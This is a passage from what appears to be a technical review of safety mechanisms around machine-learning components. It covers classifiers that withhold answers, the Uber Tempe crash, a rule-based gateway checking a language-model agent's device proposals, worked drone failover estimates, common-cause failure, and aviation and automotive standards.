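Later work on ACAS Xu raised further doubts about rules for single advisories. Bak and Tran found near collisions that came from a series of advisories, and checking each advisory separately may not prevent them. The rules may also be wrong, since Boniol and colleagues found that the original tables break some of them. If a table is right and a rule is wrong, a layer that enforces the rule would make the network's output worse. A correcting layer is therefore most useful when engineers have checked its rules against the hazard, not only against the network.

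### Classifiers that may decline to answer

When no rule identifies the wrong answers, a system can withhold answers that seem doubtful. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, describes classifiers that can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or give no answer. Ideally, such a classifier would withhold all its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

A real system can be far from this ideal, as was the gate that Guo and colleagues built for recognising warehouse workers' activities. The table gives approximate results per 100 cases, averaged over seven simulated sensor faults. Requests for new sensor data count as withheld answers.

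| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer passed on** | 29 | 5 | 34 |
| **Answer withheld** | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| **Total** | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Zoppi and colleagues propose two measures for such a table. The first, the drop in errors, is the share of wrong answers that the system withholds, here 28 / 33, or about 85 percent. The second is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, here 28 / 66, or about 42 percent, so more than half of the withheld answers were right.

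Withholding answers can greatly reduce errors even when a system can't recognise its mistakes. A gate that withheld 66 percent of answers at random would remove about 66 percent of the errors. Guo and colleagues' gate removed 85 percent, so the fair measure of its benefit is the gap of about 19 percentage points over random withholding.

SPROUT is a safety wrapper that works with classifiers whose inner workings are hidden. It calculates several measures of uncertainty for each prediction and rejects the prediction if they indicate a likely error. Using several measures helps because a network's own confidence can be high even when an input is very different from its training data. In some of its developers' tests, SPROUT rejected every wrong prediction. A wrapper that rejected every prediction would also catch every error, so engineers need to know how often SPROUT rejects correct predictions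 to judge this result.

The harm from a missing answer depends on the system. Zoppi and colleagues point out that railway equipment already treats several missed messages in a row as a fault and moves to a safe state, so it can easily handle a classifier that sometimes gives no answer. An aircraft in flight needs a backup function instead.

When a classifier withholds its answer about a traffic sign, the car can often wait for the next image, but only if the gaps between answers are short. Suppose the classifier processes ten images a second and withholds 20 percent of its answers. If each rejection were independent of the others, the chance of getting no answer from ten consecutive images, or one second of driving, would be about one in ten million. But consecutive images look alike, so glare or dirt that causes one rejection will probably cause the next. Engineers therefore have to measure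 how long the gaps last as well as how often they occur.

### The Tempe crash

Limits and delays meant to prevent false alarms can delay or block the right response. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

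| Time before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 | The radar detects the woman, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 | The label changes between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 44 | The system labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 | The system predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
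| 0.2 s | 41 | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39 | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of the woman's earlier movement, so it never detected that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A range check would miss this kind of error because a stationary object beside the car's path is a plausible output, even when it is wrong.

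The software also limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could change to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary and extreme manoeuvres.

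After the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Under the limit on change, the brakes needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the time left. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. With a limit on change of 20, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves. The suppression delayed the response, but removing it alone would have achieved little while the limit on change and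 the rule against braking for unavoidable impacts remained.

The design relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system did not alert her when that second began. She had been looking down, towards a phone that was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. In 17 of them, the factory system slowed the car enough to give her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

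After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact. It also kept the record of an object's movement when the label changed, and left Volvo's system switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, so that result doesn't show how often they would occur at 45. Where a system needs time to confirm a danger, it can brake moderately while it checks, which does little harm if the alarm is false and shortens the distance needed to stop if the danger is real.

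### Fixed checks around a language-model agent

A language model can produce almost any text, so engineers have to restrict its answers to a fixed form before they can check them. Gerlach and Fischer's *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (September 2026) describes a design that does this for hospital devices. An agent (a language model that can use software tools) reads measurements and alarms through a gateway and can propose changes, such as a new oxygen setting for a ventilator.

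The gateway is ordinary software that uses fixed rules to check that a proposal has the required fields, names a permitted device, stays within a permitted range and follows the hospital's policy. It also rejects proposals based on old data, with a limit of 5 seconds in one test. This version only records what it would have allowed, so even an accepted proposal changes nothing. In tests with simulated devices, it accepted three valid proposals, rejected four faulty ones and sent no commands.

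A fixed range gives little protection for the oxygen setting. The gateway accepts any value from 21 percent, which is about the concentration in ordinary air, to 100 percent, which is pure oxygen, so the range covers every mixture of the two. It blocks a request for 450 percent but accepts 21 percent for a patient who needs 60 percent. A useful limit would have to depend on the patient, for example on their blood oxygen level. Gerlach and Fischer exclude clinical suitability from the gateway's guarantees.

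In another test, five small or older language models interpreted the device data and passed 414 of 420 runs. The six failures came from two tasks, each of which one model failed three times. In one task, the model correctly wrote that no alarm was active but set the field for an active alarm to "true". A format check accepts this because "true" is a permitted value, and a program that read only that field would report an alarm that didn't exist.

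Comparing the field with the device's own alarm data, which the gateway already has, would catch this error. A simple program without a language model answered all 28 distinct questions in the test correctly from the same information. For questions like these, engineers can let the program answer and keep the language model for requests that fixed rules cannot handle.

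## Comparing the mechanisms on one hazard

A team protecting the drone against freezing air could mask the temperature, replace it, check the model's output or hand the decision to a backup function. The choice depends on how many dangerous errors each mechanism leaves and how many flights it prevents. Two short formulas can estimate these numbers.

### Counting errors and lost flights

Suppose a system makes *N* decisions, and a share *q* of them fall in the hazardous data region. The mechanism detects a share *d* of these cases and gives them to a substitute, which can be a backup function or the same model with a changed input. The model itself decides the cases that the mechanism misses. Outside the region, the mechanism raises a false alarm in a share *a* of cases, and the substitute decides those as well. The expected number of dangerous errors is

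errors = N[q(d·s + (1 − d)·m) + (1 − q)(a·t + (1 − a)·e)]

For the drone, a dangerous error is clearing it to fly when it should stay on the ground. Ryan Conmy and colleagues describe the drone's weakness in the cold but give no rates for it, so all the drone values in this comparison are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| N | Planned flights | 10,000 |
| q | Share of flights in freezing air | 4% |
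| d | Share of those flights that the mechanism detects | 99% |
| m | Model's error rate in freezing air | 10% |
| s | Substitute's error rate in freezing air | Depends on the mechanism |
| a | False-alarm rate in milder air | 0 at first |
| e | Model's error rate in milder air | 0.1% |
| t | Substitute's error rate in milder air | Depends on the mechanism |

A matching formula counts lost service. If the substitute grounds a share *g* of the flights it receives from inside the region and a share *h* of those from outside, then

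grounded flights = N[q·d·g + (1 − q)·a·h]

Inside the region, adding a mechanism changes the number of errors by N·q·d·(s − m), so it helps there only if the substitute makes fewer dangerous errors than the model. Better detection makes the change larger, whether it helps or harms.

### A true frost

Of the 10,000 flights, 400 pass through freezing air. Without protection, the model wrongly clears 40 of these and 9.6 of the other 9,600, or 49.6 in total.

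Masking the temperature raises the model's error rate in the cold to 20 percent. The mechanism detects 396 of the 400 cold flights, and the masked model wrongly clears 79.2 of them. The four undetected flights add 0.4 errors and the milder flights add 9.6, for a total of 89.2 errors.

| Mechanism | Assumption for freezing air | Dangerous errors | Flights the mechanism grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model errs on 10% | 49.6 | 0 |
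| Masking the temperature | Masked model errs on 20% | 89.2 | 0 |
| Replacing it with a common value | Model errs on 15% | 69.4 | 0 |
| Range check on a risk score | Check catches 20% of the errors | 41.6 | 8 |
| Failover to a cautious rule | Rule errs on 0.5% | 12.0 | 238 |

The range check requires the model to output a risk score as well, and it grounds a flight when the score is outside the limits. It stops 8 of the 40 errors in the cold, because most wrong clearances have a score within the limits. Assuming no false alarms, it grounds 8 flights.

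The cautious rule uses humidity and the weather forecast, and grounds 238 of the 396 flights it receives (60 percent). The model would have wrongly cleared about 40 of the 396, and the rule wrongly clears only 2, so at least 38 of the groundings are correct. The rule therefore grounds at most 200 safe flights.

Suppose the switch also has a 2 percent false-alarm rate in mild weather. It then sends 192 more flights to the rule, which grounds about 115 of them. The false alarms also reduce safety, raising dangerous errors from 12.0 to 12.7, because the rule's error rate of 0.5 percent is five times the model's rate in mild weather.

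Using the rule for every flight would make 50 dangerous errors, about as many as the model makes alone, and ground 6,000 flights.

### A broken thermometer

Next, suppose the thermometer fails on 100 flights. The input check detects 95 of the failures, and the model wrongly clears 10 percent of the flights on which it uses a faulty reading. This table counts errors only on those 100 flights.

| Mechanism | Substitute's error rate | Dangerous errors | Flights the mechanism grounds |
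|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 0 |
| Masking the temperature | 4% | 4.3 | 0 |
| Reading from a second source | 1% | 1.45 | 0 |
| Failover to the cautious rule | 0.5% | 0.98 | 57 |

Failover still leaves the fewest errors, but its advantage over a second source is small. It prevents about half an error more but grounds 57 flights, or 120 for each extra error prevented. In the frost case, it grounded about six flights for each error prevented. A team could reasonably choose failover for frost and a second thermometer for thermometer failure.

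A stricter option is to ground every flight with a detected failure. Ashmore and colleagues recommend a minimum equipment list of what must be present and working before a system may operate. If the thermometer is on the list, 95 flights stay on the ground and about 0.5 errors remain, all from undetected failures.

### Why the order changes

Masking nearly doubles the errors in the frost case because it removes the reading that reveals the danger. When the thermometer is broken, masking more than halves the errors, because the reading it removes is misleading and most of those flights are in mild air, where the remaining readings are enough.

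A second source shows the opposite pattern. It corrects the reading from a broken thermometer, but in a frost it only confirms the cold reading, so the model receives the same input as before and makes the same 49.6 errors.

Failover does well in both cases because its rule depends on neither the model nor the thermometer. If the rule used the thermometer, a failed sensor could make it fail too, and the estimate of 0.98 errors would no longer hold.

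Whether a masked reading is correct or faulty matters more than most differences between mechanisms, so the input check must first determine which it is.

### Changing two assumptions

The model's error rate in the cold is the least certain value, so this table repeats the frost calculation with two other rates and keeps everything else the same.

| Model's error rate in freezing air | None | Masking | Common value | Range check | Failover |
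|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.6 | 88.8 | 69.0 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| 10% | 49.6 | 89.2 | 69.4 | 41.6 | 12.0 |
| 30% | 129.6 | 90.0 | 70.2 | 105.6 | 12.8 |

With failover, the total stays between 11.6 and 12.8, so the team can predict it without knowing exactly how bad the model is. But the benefit depends heavily on how often the model errs on cold flights. If it errs on only 1 percent of them, failover still grounds 238 flights and prevents just two errors. At 30 percent, even masking is better than doing nothing, because the model would be worse with the temperature than without it.

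The other doubtful value is the 95 percent detection rate for a broken thermometer, since most checks may miss a stuck one. If the input check detects only half of the failures, masking leaves 7 errors, a second source 5.5 and failover 5.25. With each mechanism, five of those errors come from undetected failures. With a second source, raising detection from 50 to 95 percent would prevent about four errors, while switching to failover instead would prevent only a quarter of an error.

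### Rates measured in published tests

A temperature threshold might come close to 99 percent detection, but monitors for camera models do much worse. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for comparing monitors. Safety gain is the part of the unmonitored model's hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is the part that remains, and availability cost is the service lost.

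Dario and colleagues used simplified versions of these measures for their runway-finding model. They combined their checks on the operating domain and on image properties with a monitor that searches the model's internal signals for patterns unlike those recorded during correct detections. All the figures are shares of the 2,212 uncorrupted test images.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers let through | Right answers rejected |
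|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal signals | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Operating domain and internal signals | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors stop 48 percent of the model's errors and reject 39 percent of its correct answers. When the image check is added to the other two, it rejects about five more correct answers for every extra error it stops. Dario and colleagues conclude that this loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

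The drone result depends heavily on the invented 99 percent. With these rates (48 percent detection and 39 percent false alarms) in the drone formula and the same cautious rule, the drone would make about 46 dangerous errors, compared with 49.6 without protection, and the rule would ground about 2,360 flights. The rates come from a different task, so this is only an illustration.

The simplified measures also leave out the substitute's mistakes. They count every rejected wrong answer as a gain, which amounts to setting *s* to zero. The general version from Guerin and colleagues allows the safety gain to be negative, as it would be for masking the temperature in a frost.

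Reducing the remaining errors can require many more handovers. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests a learned controller for an electricity network that passes uncertain cases to a conventional optimiser. Using the optimiser in 61.5 percent of test runs removed 88.0 percent of the excess cost of breaking network limits in critical states. Using it in 75.8 percent of runs removed 94.0 percent, so increasing handovers by 14 percentage points removed another 6 points of the excess cost.

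Average rates can also hide periods when nearly every case needs the backup. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), a first model handles clear cases and sends doubtful ones to an expert model. This reduced the expert model's work by 13.2 percent on clean data. With strong sensor noise, the first model passed on 96.8 percent of cases, so the saving fell to 3.2 percent. The drone's 238 groundings would also cluster. If all 200 flights in a week passed through freezing air, the rule would ground about 119 of them.

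Engineers have to measure the substitute's error rate separately for each input and system. Brandt and colleagues found that the ranking of models under sensor faults changed from one data set to another, so a rate from someone else's system is a poor guide. The input whose loss reduces accuracy most is not always the one most worth requesting again. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, losing the trunk sensor harmed recognition most, but requesting the data again had a larger expected net benefit for the right-hand sensor.

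### From the kind of data to the mechanism

For aircraft, Kaakai and colleagues match kinds of data to possible mechanisms. They list failover, masking and value replacement for known inputs on which a model does poorly. The frost case shows that these options can have opposite effects, so a useful table also has to include when each one is unsuitable.

| Hazardous data | Mechanism to try first | Time limit | Main cost | What rules it out |
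|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reading from one source | Second source; if there is none, masking with a model trained for the gap | Until the substitute's possible error uses up the safety margin | Another sensor or model | The other inputs do not reveal the hazard, or they share the fault |
| Short gap in a slowly changing value | Last good value | Safety margin divided by the fastest possible change | Little, apart from testing | The value can jump, or the hazard may have caused the gap |
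| Rare but true value | Failover triggered by that value | The backup must take over while it can still keep the system safe | Lost service and a verified backup | The backup is no better than the model there, or needs information only the model has |
| Dangerous combination of ordinary values | Failover triggered by a joint check | As for a rare value | More testing of the boundary | The system does not measure one of the values |
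| Limited set of inputs with known wrong answers | Stored answers | The lookup must finish within one decision cycle | Memory and a complete comparison with a reference | There are too many inputs, or no trusted reference |
| Wrong value that looks ordinary | Comparison with an independent source of a different kind | The comparison must finish before the system acts | A second measurement | Both sources contain the same error |
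| Data that lead to an impossible output | Output range check, then a safe default or backup | The check must finish before the actuators respond | False alarms | Dangerous outputs look plausible, or no safe default exists |
| Missing group or unmeasured quantity | None until the system can recognise it | Before the system enters service | New data or a narrower use | – |

Kaakai and colleagues also treat values at the edge of the operating domain separately, because a model may behave differently there. They suggest monitoring for extreme values and switching to another function, as the drone does if it hands over at 1 °C.

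A pessimistic value can be a safer replacement than a common one. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) simulated one vehicle closely following another. A model estimates the road grip under the vehicle in front. If the estimate is too low, the follower underestimates how hard that vehicle can brake and stays too close. The software therefore replaces uncertain estimates with the highest grip considered possible.

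Always using that worst-case value required an average gap of 14.7 metres with a fast automatic response. Using it only when the estimate was too uncertain reduced the gap to 12.6 metres. A version that received the whole range of likely values and chose one just high enough to meet the safety limit needed 10.6 metres. The gain depended on an accurate model. In one situation with a less accurate estimate, neither method did better than always using the worst-case value.

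This works because a standard formula turns grip into distance, and a higher grip always gives a longer gap. The drone's model has no such guarantee. Replacing a missing temperature with −10 °C would put the model in the region where it makes most of its dangerous errors. The pessimistic value should go to the cautious rule instead, provided that rule grounds more flights when it is colder.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* also requires that engineers establish the worst-case value independently of the model and that the model's estimate of its own uncertainty be trustworthy. A confidently wrong model would not trigger the replacement. According to the paper, the method in its present form is unlikely to be acceptable for the most critical aircraft functions, because it reduces a safety margin to gain performance.

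The mechanisms also differ in how much development work and hardware they need. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* rates several approaches from 0 (none) to 3 (high) for workload, hardware, difficulty and rework after retraining. An external safety monitor scores 3 for hardware but only 1 for difficulty and 1 for rework, since a retrained model needs only a new integration test. Three or more redundant models score 3 for workload, hardware and difficulty, and 2 for rework. These scores are the researchers' rough judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that a monitor is the better choice for a model that will change often.

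Stored answers reduce verification work less. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* points out that the model and the store each decide part of the input space alone, so both need the full integrity level of the function. If the store could do the whole job, the team also has to explain why it needs the model. For collision avoidance, the reason was to save memory, which would not justify the method for a drone with one simple temperature rule.

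### When no mechanism is enough

After failover, 9.6 of the drone's 12.0 expected errors come from milder air. Even a perfect mechanism for freezing air would leave those 9.6. If the operator can accept only 5 dangerous errors in 10,000 flights, the team has to find a second hazardous region or improve the model in milder air. With the same failover, improving the model enough would mean cutting its error rate in milder air from 0.1 percent to about 0.027 percent.

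This changes which data the team should collect. More data from winter flights would hardly reduce total errors, because the model now decides only the four cold flights that the switch misses, and those contribute 0.4 errors. To reduce errors further, the team needs examples of the mistakes the model makes in milder air. Winter data are still useful if the aim is to recover lost service by letting the model decide cold flights again instead of the rule.

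If no backup is good enough, the operator can narrow the operating domain instead. Under a ban on flying in freezing air, the drone stays on the ground for the 396 flights where the check detects that condition, and about 10.0 errors remain. This prevents two more errors than failover but loses 158 more flights. That may be worthwhile for a drone that carries parcels over a town, but an operator delivering urgent medical supplies would need to arrange other transport.

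A narrower domain still has to be enforceable. If the drone has no reliable thermometer, the operator cannot enforce a temperature limit, but could stop flights in winter or use the drone only in a warmer region. Similarly, a clinic that does not record ethnicity could withhold the diabetes model from all patients until it can identify the missing group. Both restrictions remove more service than the hazard requires, because the operator and the clinic cannot tell when the hazard is present.

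Narrowing the documented operating domain does not protect a drone that is already in the air. If the weather could turn cold mid-flight and there is no fallback plan, the operator should not permit the flight, however good the monitor is.

The specified domain is sometimes too small for the real job. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off function specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound), although heavy cargo aircraft often go faster during take-off. The designers can exclude those aircraft or raise the limit to Mach 0.5, but raising it requires training and test data for the added speeds before the model may handle them. Kaakai and colleagues therefore recommend examining the out-of-domain inputs that appear in service, since a growing number may mean the specification is wrong.

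## Keeping the mechanisms independent of the model

Failover's low error counts depended on a cautious rule that did not use the drone's thermometer. A monitor or backup that shares a weakness with the model may help much less than its own error rate suggests.

Suppose a model overlooks 1 percent of dangerous situations, and so does the monitor that guards it. The chance that both overlook the same situation is

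P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the model missed)

Suppose the model and its monitor each miss 1 percent of situations. If their failures are independent, the monitor also misses 1 percent of the situations the model misses, so 0.01 percent of all situations get past both. If the monitor misses everything the model misses, 1 percent get past both and the monitor adds no protection.

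Most systems lie somewhere between. A simple approximation, the beta-factor model, assumes that each layer misses a share *p* of situations and that a share β of those misses come from causes that defeat both layers:

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* at 1 percent, it gives these results.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Situations both layers miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
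| 1% | 198 |
| 10% | 1,081 |
| 50% | 5,025 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

When β is 10 percent, common causes account for 1,000 of the 1,081 joint misses. Removing every other fault from both layers would prevent only the remaining 81.

Two layers can also fail together without sharing any parts, because the same situations may be hard for both. Suppose a tenth of pedestrians are in the dark, and each layer misses 9.1 percent of those but only 0.1 percent of pedestrians in good light. Each layer then misses 1 percent overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both layers miss about 829 pedestrians in a million, compared with 100 if their failures were independent across all pedestrians.

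### One thermometer for two layers

Suppose the drone's model and its monitor each miss 1 percent of 100,000 planned flights through freezing air. Half of each layer's misses happen because its thermometer is stuck at a mild value, and the other half have separate causes. (These figures are invented.)

| Arrangement | Freezing flights that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| One thermometer feeds both layers | 503 |
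| Each layer has its own thermometer, and the two fail independently | 10 |
| Each layer has its own thermometer, but a tenth of thermometer failures affect both | 59 |

If both layers rely on one thermometer, both fail on the 500 flights when it sticks. A second thermometer removes most of these misses, but ice may block both in the same cloud, or both may lose power together. The A330's two neighbouring angle-of-attack sensors had a similar weakness.

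A different kind of measurement is therefore safer than a second copy of the same instrument. For example, the monitor could use a weather forecast, which ice on the drone can't affect. Engineers also have to look for common causes of failure in the software and its development. If a team trains a monitor on the same warm-weather flights as the model, both will lack examples of cold weather.

### What the safety standards require

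*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* examined the edition of ISO 26262 in force in mid-2018, which lists six methods for detecting errors and four for handling them. Most of these methods correspond to a safety mechanism used around a model.

| Method in ISO 26262 | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|
| **Detecting errors** | |
| Range checks of input and output data | Limits on readings, and output range monitoring |
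| Plausibility check | Comparing an answer with the situation, such as "safe" with the air temperature |
| Detection of data errors | Checks for missing or corrupted readings |
| External monitoring facility | A monitor outside the model |
| Control flow monitoring | None; it checks that program steps run in the right order |
| Diverse software design | A second model or a conventional algorithm for the same job |
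| **Handling errors** | |
| Static recovery mechanism | Returning the software that runs the model to a working state |
| Graceful degradation | Failover to a simpler backup |
| Independent parallel redundancy | A backup that runs alongside the model |
| Correcting codes for data | Value replacement, although a code restores the original value and a substitute only estimates it |

Input masking and output masking have no separate entry. They are closest to graceful degradation, because the system keeps running with less information or fewer answers.

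According to the paper, range checks work as well for a learned model as for ordinary software. Plausibility checks and external monitors cover only what engineers can specify. Engineers can't fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but they can write a rule that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall. In the paper's example, a car treats every object below that height as a pedestrian whenever its model is unsure.

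These methods matter more for a learned model because few of the usual ways of verifying software apply to it. The paper estimates that when engineers have a specification but can't interpret the model, they can use only about a quarter of the standard's verification methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* cites a clause in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, that requires a monitor to be sufficiently independent of the model if it is to take over the model's safety duty. Engineers must analyse common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one part's failure brings down another, and remove their causes. For instance, a model that runs too long can delay the drone's monitor if the two share a processor, but not if the monitor has its own.

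The same paper suggests using three or more redundant models without a monitor. It argues that because ISO 26262 treats three independent faults at once as safe to ignore, three simultaneous model errors might qualify too. The models would need different designs, training data and development teams. This remains a proposal, and its weakness is that three separately built models may all struggle with the same image, such as one of pedestrians in the dark.

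Even an independent monitor may have to act more often than its designers planned for. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, warns that an AI component can increase the number of demands on a conventional safety system. A protective layer that fails once in 1,000 demands would fail about once in 1,000 years if a conventional controller triggered it once a year, but about once in 19 years if a learned controller triggered it once a week.

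Aviation grades its functions from A, the most critical, to E. Under current practice, a simple monitor can meet level A while the complex function it guards meets level C. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* lists three conditions for applying this to a learned model:

1. The model itself must reach at least level C.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the model, in all operating conditions.
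3. No failure of the model may cause the monitor to fail.

Separation can satisfy the third condition, but according to the paper, it is unclear whether any learned model can satisfy the first two. Designers may also claim the reduction only once, so if they have already lowered the model's level because of a backup elsewhere in the aircraft, they can't lower it again because of the monitor.

### Newer standards for AI

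ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469, notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. Its scope includes conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI system controls, as in most of the drone examples. It discusses ways to detect when to switch, supervision that keeps a system within safe limits, and redundancy. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements.

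In September 2023, ISO and IEC approved work on a successor, TS 22440, to turn that material into requirements. They planned to publish it in 2026, but it was still a committee draft that spring. For road vehicles, ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring in service.

Until requirements for AI mature, a team can base its safety case on the older standards by keeping the model out of the safety function. The IET describes this as current practice under IEC 61508. The team must still analyse how the model could affect safety indirectly, for example by supplying data to a safety function.

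### The European aviation regulator's guidance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper describes "safety risk mitigation" as an extra layer to address the risk that remains when an applicant can't fully explain a model or show that its training was sound. The applicant first decides whether this layer is necessary, considering how critical the model is, how much authority it has and how it has performed in service.

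The paper's main example is a monitor that checks the model's output in real time, disables the AI system when necessary and hands over to a traditional backup. Applicants may also let users switch the model off if its errors would distract them. Applicants must include the extra layer in the safety assessment, which may lead to requirements that the layer be independent of the model. The layer can't compensate for a missing safety assessment or poor information security.

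EASA also initially ruled out AI components containing items at levels A or B, and did not allow designers to lower the level of any item inside an AI component. A team therefore can't put a model and its monitor into one AI component and use the monitor to justify developing the model less rigorously.

Under this guidance, monitoring continues throughout service. Applicants define target values, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, then use recorded data to look for shrinking safety margins. They also specify how the system will monitor its operating domain and detect unfamiliar inputs.

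EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A switch that relies on someone on board to notice an error is no longer enough for such operations.

Separately, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to individual fields of aviation.

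In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) took a similar view of AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need it if a safety activity relies on the output without that check.

### What the monitor watches

A monitor or a backup alone is usually not enough. If a monitor can only disconnect the model, the system loses the function the model provided. With a backup but no monitor, the system depends on the model to detect its own failure, which won't happen when the model is wrong with high confidence. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* therefore compares designs in which a monitor switches from the model to a backup.

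| What the monitor watches | What it has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs | Which inputs lead the model to fail | It can't detect a wrong answer to an input that looks normal |
| The model's outputs | Which answers are safe | Whether an answer is safe often depends on inputs the monitor doesn't receive |
| Both | Which answers are safe for which inputs | It is harder to build and verify, and a faulty input can mislead both layers |
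| Conditions measured by a separate sensor | In which conditions the model performs poorly | It covers only conditions that engineers have identified |

Watching both is a good choice for the drone because the monitor needs only the rule that the output must not be "safe" below 0 °C. A monitor with its own thermometer also avoids sharing an input with the model. A camera model is harder to guard because a monitor that could determine the correct answer for every image would be as complex as the model.

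A monitor that watches outputs can fail because of timing. Suppose a model answers within 50 milliseconds but its monitor needs 200 to analyse the same scene. A car travelling at 20 metres a second moves 3 metres in the extra 150 milliseconds, so the monitor may compare the answer with a situation that no longer exists. The model's answer and the monitor's analysis need matching time stamps.

If the monitor uses the same scaled and gap-filled data as the model, a fault in the scaling or gap-filling can cause errors in both. Designers can avoid this by giving the monitor the raw readings. Alternatively, they can develop the shared data preparation to the monitor's integrity level, which costs more but keeps the model and monitor working from the same values.

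The paper cites researchers who object to giving the monitor its own sensors. They argue that the main system will always have better sensors and perception than the monitor, so the monitor should use the same inputs. A monitor with a crude separate sensor may be independent, but it can be so cautious that the vehicle is barely usable.

### Letting the monitor use the model's answers

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for this problem. It starts from an earlier Simplex design for cars, in which a learned system drives and a conventional algorithm searches laser-scanner data for obstacles. The algorithm only has to establish that an object is there, not identify it, and engineers can specify that requirement.

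The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.2 metres, for example, it would detect any obstacle at least 0.7 metres tall from 50 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared could then travel at up to about 22 metres a second and still stop in time, ignoring delays.

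This monitor can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake to a halt for a vehicle parked safely beside the car's path. The learned system detects lanes, but strict separation prevents the monitor from using that information.

Bansal and colleagues allow it under conditions that depend on how information flows through the software. Suppose the monitor guards the model's obstacle detector.

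| Source of the information | May the monitor use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A function that neither feeds the obstacle detector nor receives data from it, such as lane detection | Yes | A fault in the obstacle detector can't reach the monitor through it |
| A function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as shared image preparation | No | One fault could mislead both the detector and the monitor |
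| A function that uses the obstacle detector's results, such as route planning | No | It would create a loop, which the proof does not cover |

The proof treats the software as a network in which faults can travel along each connection. If only the obstacle detector fails, the monitor still receives correct lane data and its own laser data, so it catches the missed obstacle. The original guarantee covered only this case, so it still holds.

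If lane detection fails as well, the guarantee no longer applies and the design becomes less safe than strict separation. Let *f₁* be the chance that the lane fault alone leads to a dangerous driving decision, *f₂* the chance that an unguarded missed obstacle leads to one, and *f₃* the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The last column uses invented values of *f₁* = 0.3, *f₂* = 0.9 and *f₃* = 0.5.

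| Design | Chance of a dangerous decision when both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that doesn't use the lanes | f₁ | 0.30 |
| Monitor that uses the lanes | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.615 |
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.93 |

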